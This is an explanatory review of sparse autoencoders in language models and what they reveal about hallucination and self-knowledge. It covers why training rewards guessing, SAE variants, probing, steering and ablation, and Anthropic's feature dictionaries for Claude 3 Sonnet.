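# Sparse autoencoder features in large language models and what they reveal about hallucination and self-knowledge

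## Hallucination, self-knowledge and sparse autoencoders: the basic ideas

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active units, out of many thousands or millions. Researchers train SAEs on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the hope that each unit will stand for one thing the model represents, such as a place or a mistake in computer code. Some units become active when the text contains a name the model has no facts about, or when the model's answer is likely to be wrong. These units suggest that a model can carry information about its own ignorance even while it hallucinates, which means producing fluent output that is false or unsupported.

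In this field, self-knowledge means information inside a model about its own knowledge, abilities or internal states, whether or not the model can express it in words. The term does not imply consciousness. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, apply it to internal signals of whether a model recognises a name. They caution that such signals need not imply any other kind of self-knowledge.

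### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update to each token's list and adds it to the list. This running list is called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

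An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in many SAE experiments, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each residual-stream activation. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first at which the model has the whole name available. Many experiments on hallucination therefore measure activations at that token.

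Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining adjusts it to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training on example answers and on human or automated ratings turns the base model into a chat model, which answers questions and sometimes declines to. Declining for lack of information is called a knowledge refusal, as opposed to declining a dangerous request. Pretraining does little to encourage knowledge refusals, since the most likely text after "was born on" is a date.

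### Why training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real birthday is in autumn. This is an extrinsic hallucination, one that conflicts with the training data or the outside world. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the prompt itself, as when the same model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Inventing an unknown fact, such as the birthday, is also called confabulation.

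False statements in the training text explain some of this, but not all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining creates errors even when every training sentence is true. They relate writing valid text to the task of telling valid text from errors. Suppose there are |V| plausible strings that are valid and |E| that are errors, and test a classifier on an equal mixture of valid training text and randomly chosen errors. Any language model can do this job if one counts a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then:

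error rate of the model's text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

The factor of two comes from the equal mixture. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Valid strings that the classifier wrongly rejects also carry half weight in the test. The model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability under the model is at most |V|/|E|. If the model is well calibrated, it must give the rest of their true probability to other strings below the threshold, all of which are errors.

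A model can learn to separate good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, and each person has 364 wrong dates. In a simplified setting with such arbitrary facts, the proof shows that the hallucination rate has a lower bound of roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound applies to base models with calibrated probabilities. It does not predict how often a chat model will hallucinate, because post-training can teach the model to abstain.

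Whether hallucination is inevitable depends partly on what counts as a hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable "ground truth" on every input. Under that definition, "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination whenever the ground truth contains an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai work, argues that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. OpenAI's definition, which does not count abstaining as hallucination, is more useful for a user who minds a false date more than a missing one.

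Post-training has not eliminated hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models from 2025 answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, so the change would lower their scores on a normal leaderboard. They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If an error loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the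 chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75 per cent for a penalty of three points.

Human ratings can both encourage and reduce hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, but training on human feedback has also reduced some kinds of hallucination, including common misconceptions.

### Missing facts, failed recall and ignorance that goes unadmitted

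A model can get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate these cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually produces it when given the original passage up to that point. They count it as known if the model usually answers four questions correctly, two that ask about the fact in its original direction and two that ask about it in reverse. A model might say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

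GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but leading models could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without "thinking", the intermediate text that a model can write before its answer. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models had encoded but did not know directly. The gap between encoding and knowledge is wider because the test for knowledge is stricter, requiring success on all four questions, while encoding requires success on only one of two tasks. The use of Wikipedia also favours the models, since developers very probably train on it. Even so, the result suggests that an "unknown name" feature in a large model may mark facts that the model has encoded but cannot recall.

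Failing to admit ignorance is a separate fault from lacking a fact or being unable to recall it. In either case, a model may decline to answer or invent something. Calderon and colleagues' scores do not distinguish these outcomes because they exclude responses that don't attempt an answer. To admit ignorance, a model needs some signal that the fact is unavailable, and that signal must affect what it writes.

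### Early evidence that models know what they know

Behavioural evidence for such a signal predates the evidence from SAEs. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they asked a model whether an answer it had written was true or false, and called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). Answers with a P(True) above one half were far more likely to be correct than answers in general, and the model judged better when it could also see several of its other attempts. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) was poorly calibrated. It usually stayed near one half and did not match how often the answers were right.

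The second measure, P(IK) (for "I know"), is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it knows the answer. The team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an extra output, to predict the share that were correct. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer receives a higher score than one it cannot, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached 0.864. The trivia-trained predictor reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on maths word problems and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages. Adding passage completion, arithmetic and Python to the training raised the LAMBADA figure to 0.853.

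P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This suggests some real self-knowledge, though the effect was small. The team also fine-tuned the whole model to produce P(IK), so the training may have created part of the ability they were measuring.

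Other work assessed self-knowledge from the model's replies. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) gave models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and checked whether the replies resembled a set of sentences that express uncertainty. This measures whether a model expresses uncertainty about the right questions, but explaining what produces that uncertainty requires studying the model's activations.

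### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the strength of the feature is the distance along that direction. An activation is then a weighted sum:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here each d is the direction of a feature and each a is that feature's strength. For any given token, nearly all the strengths are zero.

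Features are hard to find by looking at neurons, the individual units inside a layer, because many neurons respond to unrelated mixtures of inputs. Researchers call this property polysemanticity. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, since nothing in its design makes them more meaningful than any other direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation for polysemanticity in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Each active feature then also registers weakly as many others. The network can tolerate this interference when features are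 sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this trade-off by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks, and the view that single neurons are mostly unreadable has since met strong challenges. Still, superposition gave researchers a reason to look for directions rather than neurons, and SAEs are the most common tool for finding them.

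### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of learned numbers, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, which makes it a candidate feature. The matching column of D is its direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries of 73,728 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, or 32 latents for every number in the activation. On average, 80 to 320 of them were active at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had already scaled the method to millions of latents in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

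Training runs the language model over a large body of text, collects its activations and adjusts the SAE to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latent values, and the weight λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The SAE could lower this penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every latent value and lengthening the directions to match. Trainers prevent this by holding each direction at length one or, as Templeton and colleagues do, by multiplying each value in the penalty by the length of its direction. Training doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should find. Researchers label the latents afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate them most.

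A two-number activation shows how the loss works. Suppose x = (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary has three directions of length one: horizontal (1, 0), vertical (0, 1) and diagonal (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly with 1.2 on the horizontal latent and 1.6 on the vertical one, which gives an L1 penalty of 2.8. It can also rebuild x exactly with 2 on the diagonal latent alone, which gives a penalty of 2. Since both reconstructions are exact, using the single latent gives the lower loss.

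The penalty also pushes the diagonal latent below its true value of 2. With λ = 0.4 and a value v on that latent, the loss is (2 − v)² + 0.4v. Its minimum is 0.76, at v = 1.8, compared with 0.80 at v = 2. The reconstruction at 1.8 is slightly wrong, but the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error. This effect is called shrinkage, and it biases every active latent towards zero.

### Variants and the problems they address

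In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Suppose the encoder in the example measures x along each of the three directions, giving 1.2, 1.6 and 2. ReLU keeps all three values, so the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice the activation. Lowering the offsets would set the two unwanted latents to zero, but would also make their values too low when they should be active. A JumpReLU threshold of 1.7 keeps only the diagonal latent and leaves its value at 2.

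JumpReLU training penalises the number of active latents (the L0 count) instead of their total value, so the penalty for an active latent is the same at 1.8 as at 2. Because the count changes in jumps, ordinary training has no slope to follow, so the method estimates one from values close to the threshold. Researchers still cannot choose the average number of active latents directly and have to search for a penalty weight that produces it.

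TopK SAEs make that choice explicit. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the k largest latents for each token, set the others to zero and drop the penalty. With k = 1, the example again yields a single latent at 2. In their tests, up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures, meaning that they stopped activating during training and wasted capacity. A better starting point for the encoder, together with an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, cut the share to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

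A fixed k gives every token the same number of active latents, however complicated the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so the average per token is k but individual tokens can differ. Some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Reconstruction was better than with TopK in both models tested. After training, a single threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so the finished SAE works like a JumpReLU SAE.

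None of these changes addresses a problem with the sparsity objective itself. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how larger dictionaries can break up general concepts. In feature splitting, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a general punctuation latent. In feature absorption, a latent for female names fails to activate on "Lily" because a dedicated "Lily" latent activates instead. Feature composition merges independent concepts. In the paper's example, if a model represented "red" and "triangle" on perpendicular axes, the sparsity penalty would still favour a single "red triangle" latent over a separate latent for each concept.

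A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, consists of several dictionaries nested inside one another. The first block of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own, the first two blocks must do so together, and so on. Early latents therefore have to stay general, while later ones can specialise. This design reduced absorption on Gemma 2 2B but made reconstruction slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it does not guarantee that separate training runs will find the same features. Absorption matters for self-knowledge because a latent for unfamiliar names could have similar gaps. It might miss unfamiliar footballers, for example, and a researcher who tested it only on films would not notice.

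A transcoder has the same sparse middle layer as an SAE, but it takes the input to a layer, usually to its MLP, and predicts the output, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. A transcoder's latents therefore stand in for a step of computation, and researchers can trace how latents in one layer feed latents in the next. They still have to test the path in the original model because they traced it through the transcoders.

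### Probing, steering and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether the model will answer a question correctly. Success on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The probe may also have learned a different property that correlates with the label. For example, if every unknown name in the data is longer than the known names, a probe that detects only length will score well.

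The same test can be applied to one latent at a time. For each of 61 tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a one-variable classifier to each latent and kept the best latent. Among many thousands of latents, some will fit by chance, so the best one needs a further test on data that wasn't used to choose it.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The usual method adds a multiple of a latent's direction d to the activation x, giving x + αd. Another method fixes the latent at a chosen value. If steering makes the model decline questions that it normally answers, the direction can cause refusals, but this doesn't prove that it causes them in ordinary use. The added vector can also be very large. Ferrando and colleagues chose values of α about twice the length of the residual-stream activation. Any change of that size might disturb a model, so they also steered with ten random latents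 for comparison.

Ablation removes a direction from the model's activations. For a direction d of length one, it replaces the activation x with x − (x·d)d, where x·d is the component of x along d. Ferrando and colleagues also made a permanent version, which alters the model's weights so that no layer can write to the direction. If a behaviour disappears after ablation, the model probably depended on something in that direction. A behaviour that persists is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, because the model may have another way to produce the same result.

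Overlap between directions complicates both methods. In the example above, removing the horizontal direction from (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0, 1.6), which also lowers the reading along the diagonal from 2 to 1.28. An effect that seems to come from one latent may therefore come partly from latents with similar directions. Comparing the result with those for similar directions, as well as random ones, helps to separate these effects.

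### Four questions about any claim of self-knowledge

Claims that a model "knows" it is ignorant can mean several different things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Is the information present in the model? A probe can settle this, provided that it works on new kinds of question and that difficulty, fame or wording cannot explain its success.

2. Does one latent track it? The latent must be active when the property holds and quiet when it does not, across many subjects. Information can be present without this, spread over many latents or missing from the dictionary.

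3. Does the model use it? Here researchers have to intervene. The strongest case combines steering that produces the behaviour, ablation that removes it, and control directions that do neither.

4. Can the model report it? A sentence such as "I'm not sure" is not enough, because a model can learn from its training text where such sentences usually appear. The report has to change when researchers change the internal state, and to change in the matching way. A model can also use a signal that it cannot report, much as a person can catch a ball without being able to describe how.

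## Claude 3 Sonnet: finding millions of features in a production model

Claude 3 Sonnet was the medium-sized model in a family that Anthropic released in March 2024. Anthropic's researchers had already found readable latents in a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues tested this by training three dictionaries on Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. Anthropic published the results in May 2024 and posted them to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

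The dictionaries contain latents for famous people, countries, programming errors, deception and Sonnet's own role as an assistant, among many other things. The study did not measure hallucination, but later experiments on it use the same steps of training a dictionary, labelling its latents and steering with them. Sonnet's dictionaries show how each step can go wrong.

### Training the three dictionaries

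All three dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where the team expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layers, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. Using the residual stream also helps with cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each contribute part of a feature. An SAE on the residual stream can capture the parts from all earlier layers together, but it misses any part that later layers add.

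The training text resembled Sonnet's pretraining data and included no images and no conversations in Sonnet's chatbot format. Some latents still responded to images, such as a Golden Gate Bridge latent that was active on pictures of the bridge. The lack of conversations matters more for research on self-knowledge, because a model learns to decline questions mainly in post-training.

The team used scaling laws to plan the training. The cost of training an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so a fixed budget can pay for a large dictionary with short training or a small one with long training. The team trained SAEs with many combinations and recorded the lowest loss at each budget. This loss fell approximately as a power law:

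lowest loss ≈ a × (compute)^(−b)

Under a power law, each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. The results form a straight line on logarithmic axes, which researchers can extend to budgets they have not tried. The best numbers of latents and training steps also followed power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to choose the length of the 34-million-latent run, and a similar trend to choose learning rates.

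Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with lower loss tended to be easier to interpret, but they had no direct measure of dictionary quality and called the loss an imperfect proxy for it.

Gao and colleagues fitted similar curves to their dictionaries for GPT-4 and found that part of the error did not shrink as dictionaries grew. For 32 active latents per token and a dictionary of n latents, their formula works out as:

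unexplained share of variance ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

This gives 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million, and the value never falls below 0.20. One possible reason is that activations contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary can describe efficiently.

In Sonnet's three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so their squared error was at most 35 per cent of the error from always guessing the average activation. If Sonnet uses information in the unexplained part, the latents' labels won't cover it.

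Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, which in this study meant inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million working latents, only about 11 times as many as the smallest, although it was 32 times the size.

### How a latent gets a label

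Researchers usually base a latent's label on the passages that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the 20 passages that activated each latent most strongly, along with samples from weaker ranges. Claude models wrote many of the short descriptions because nobody could read examples for millions of latents.

The team then tested specificity, which asks whether the labelled concept is present when the latent is active. They did this for four latents with simple labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. For each, they took about 1,000 passages that activated the latent and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the label fitted the highlighted words:

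- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: the label is related to the passage, but only vaguely or away from the highlighted words.
- 2: the label is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them.
- 3: the label cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

The strongest activations all fitted the labels well, but the fit worsened as activations weakened. The bridge latent, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The team chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the scores do not represent the whole dictionary.

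A second automated test uses randomly chosen latents. Claude 3 Opus reads some examples for each latent, writes an explanation of it, and uses that explanation to predict how active the latent will be on new text. Accurate predictions suggest that the explanation is good. Researchers later used random dictionaries to test whether a good score also shows that the latent matches something real in the model.

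Neither test measures sensitivity, which is how reliably the latent is active when the concept is present. Specificity is easier to measure because researchers only have to judge passages where the latent is active. To measure sensitivity, they need an unbiased collection of passages about the concept, including those where the latent is inactive. A latent may also appear insensitive because its label is too broad. For example, a latent that responds only to famous bridges will be inactive on an obscure one, but the fault is in the label if it is labelled "bridges". Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check of sensitivity, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge latent had the highest average activation in every language.

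For a hallucination detector, sensitivity matters as much as specificity. Suppose a test contains 1,000 unfamiliar names and a latent is active on 100 names, 95 of them unfamiliar. The latent's specificity is 95 per cent, but it misses 905 of the unfamiliar names.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested sensitivity without a label by having language models write new passages resembling those that activated a latent, then checking whether the latent was active on them. Many latents that seemed easy to interpret had poor sensitivity. Human raters confirmed that the passages the latents missed resembled the originals. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven kinds of SAE. A larger dictionary may therefore cover more concepts but detect each one less reliably.

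Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an earlier automated method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". Showing the labelling model examples on which a latent is inactive can help prevent this mistake. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the model receives ten documents that activate the latent and ten that do not, and has to identify what separates them.

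### Comparison with neurons

An SAE would add little if its latents merely copied the model's neurons, so Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 per cent of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When the researchers read examples for some of these pairs, the latent and the neuron seemed to have almost nothing in common. In a test on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, Claude 3 Opus produced much better explanations for the latents than for the neurons.

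*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical review on an online forum, objects that 0.3 is a surprisingly high correlation. In the reviewer's simulation with random numbers, the best match stayed below 0.02. However, random numbers are a poor comparison, because some correlation between neurons and latents is to be expected. Both respond to the same text, and neurons in earlier layers help produce the activations that the SAE reconstructs. At 0.3, a straight-line prediction from the neuron accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in the latent, so most latents are related to neurons without being copies of them.

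### The code-error latent

The researchers' most detailed test of a label concerned a latent, in the smallest dictionary, that responds to errors in computer code. They found the latent using a short Python function that should add two variables, "left" and "right", but misspells the second as "rihgt". The latent was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards.

They then tested other explanations for this activity. The latent was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in directions in ordinary English, so it did not detect spelling mistakes in general. It was active on code that divided by zero or asked a function to repeat a word minus one times, so it was not limited to spelling mistakes in code either. It was also active on attempts to add text to a number and on assertions that 1 equals 2. The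 team concluded that it represents a broad range of code errors, and suspected that other latents represent other kinds.

To test whether the latent affects Sonnet's output, they used steering. They split each activation x into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, fixed the chosen latent at a new value inside the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. If the latent's original value is z, its new value is v and its direction is d, the result is:

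new activation = x + (v − z)d

The team made this change at every token. They first gave Sonnet a correct addition function and a request to add 1 and 2, and fixed the latent at three times its highest value in the training data. Sonnet then produced a false error message stating that Python could not add two integers, so raising a single latent had caused a hallucination.

For the opposite test, the researchers used the version with the misspelled variable and fixed the latent at minus five times its maximum. Sonnet correctly predicted an error message without steering, but with steering it gave 3, the answer the correct function would have produced. When they added the symbol that starts a new line of Python, Sonnet rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, though this result depended on the details of the prompt.

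These tests are good evidence that the direction can control how Sonnet treats errors. A random disturbance might damage the output, but it would be unlikely to produce a false error in one case and remove a real one in the other. The tests are weaker evidence about what Sonnet does normally. An SAE latent never goes below zero, so setting one to minus five times its maximum is very different from switching it off. The team said such extreme values were usually necessary, perhaps because related latents are normally active together and the team changed only one. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet's output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

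The errors were also all in text that Sonnet was reading, so the results do not show whether the latent activates when Sonnet itself makes a mistake, such as giving a wrong date.

### Active latents and influential latents

A latent can be strongly active without having much effect on the answer. Templeton and colleagues showed this with a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The state is California, so the correct answer is Sacramento. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much this changed Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", its most likely wrong answer.

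The five most influential latents represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are concepts a person might use to reach the answer. But the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten most influential. Across this example and one about emotions, the correlation between a latent's activation and the effect of removing it was 0.12.

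Testing every latent this way is slow because each needs its own run of the model. A faster method, called attribution, estimates each latent's effect from the slope of the model's output with respect to that latent's activation. These estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effects. The team described the basketball question as somewhat cherry-picked, because other prompts gave less clear results, but it still shows that a researcher looking for the cause of a hallucination cannot assume the most active latents are responsible.

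### Do labels describe only the strongest activations?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a more serious objection about labels. When the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active, it is usually only weakly active, and according to the specificity scores, the typical text at those levels has nothing to do with the bridge. The reviewer roughly estimates from the graph that the label fits fewer than 10 per cent of the latent's activations, and compares this choice of label to naming water "the drowning liquid".

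The objection matters for any system that monitors a model. An alarm that responds to every activation of the code-error latent would go off on a lot of correct code. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss some real errors.

Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged that weak activations were less specific. They argued that this was not a great concern because the largest activations influence the model most, and noted that setting weak ones to zero can improve specificity with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. A commenter on the review similarly suggested weighting each activation by its strength. If 90 per cent of a latent's activations have a strength of 1 and do not fit the label, while 10 per cent have a strength of 20 and do, the label fits only a tenth of the activations but 69 per cent of the total strength.

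Some evidence for this reply comes from a smaller model. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines a latent that activates when the word "board" is about to be repeated. The latent had many false positives at low strengths, but most of its total activation came from cases that fitted the label. Some of the apparent false positives were real cases that the researchers' simple test had missed. Others might have come from a dictionary too small to separate every feature.

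The reply is adequate for someone who wants to know what a latent mainly contributes to the model. It does not solve the problem for an alarm that treats all activations alike, because weak activations would also trigger false alarms. The reviewer suggested ignoring activations below about half the maximum, which would make the labels more accurate, but researchers would still need to measure how many real cases fall below that threshold. Gao and colleagues also found this problem outside Sonnet. Their design removes small activations, but many randomly chosen activations of their latents still did not fit a single concept, especially in GPT-4.

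### Concepts missing from the dictionary

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. To see whether the largest dictionary had a latent for each borough, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet each borough's name and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human judged whether any explanation singled out that borough. They found such latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

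The team ran the same search on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Names that appeared more often were more likely to have their own latent. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, that frequency was somewhat less than one appearance in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working latents.

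This limit affects the obscure people and places that models are most likely to get wrong. Researchers studying hallucination may still be able to avoid it by looking for a general feature such as "unfamiliar name", because unfamiliar names are common as a group even though each one is rare.

The SAE's reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, the SAE could represent New York City with two latents together, one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Failing to find a latent for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

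Larger dictionaries cover some concepts that smaller ones miss and divide others more finely. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger two also have latents about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* questions whether important features persist as dictionary size changes. Of 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic listed from the smallest dictionary, the reviewer could match only 7 with latents listed from the largest. A commenter replied that Anthropic's list was probably incomplete and that a full search would find more matches. The low count is a reason to test whether a latent reappears in larger dictionaries, but it does not show that most latents disappear.

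Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They estimated that finding all the features in all layers with their methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet.

### Later dictionaries for GPT-4, Gemma and Qwen

The dictionary that Gao and colleagues built for GPT-4 had more working latents than Sonnet's largest because so few of its latents were dead. They trained it on 40 billion tokens from a layer about five sixths of the way through the model. To test how much it missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its pretraining compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on a common alternative measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions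 with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Even a poor reconstruction can score well on this measure, because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive.

Researchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI could not run such experiments on Sonnet or GPT-4, because the models' weights are private. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) addressed this by releasing more than 400 dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The dictionaries have over 30 million latents in total, similar to Sonnet's largest dictionary, but the latents are spread over many layers and many probably overlap. Training the dictionaries took more than 20 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Most are for base models, so they are less suited to studying how a chat model declines a question.

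The dictionaries still fail to capture part of the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on Wikipedia text, one Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with an average of 38 active latents left 23 per cent of the variance unexplained. Another of the same size, with an average of 76, left 19 per cent.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The team also made a chat-model version of every dictionary by training the dictionary further on the chat model's own replies to users' prompts. This adds the conversations that were missing from the data used to train Sonnet's dictionaries. The team trained some dictionaries several times from different random starting points, so researchers can check whether a latent reappears across runs.

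In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released dictionaries for seven of its models, only one of which is a chat model. Almost all of the dictionaries have a negligible number of dead latents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, but these were trained on educational web text, not conversations.

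| Dictionaries | Models | Latents in each dictionary | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | about 1, 4 and 34 million | the middle layer |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | up to 16 million | one late layer |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) | 16,000 to 1 million | all in 2B and 9B, three in 27B |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | 16,000 to 1 million | all |
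| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 | all |

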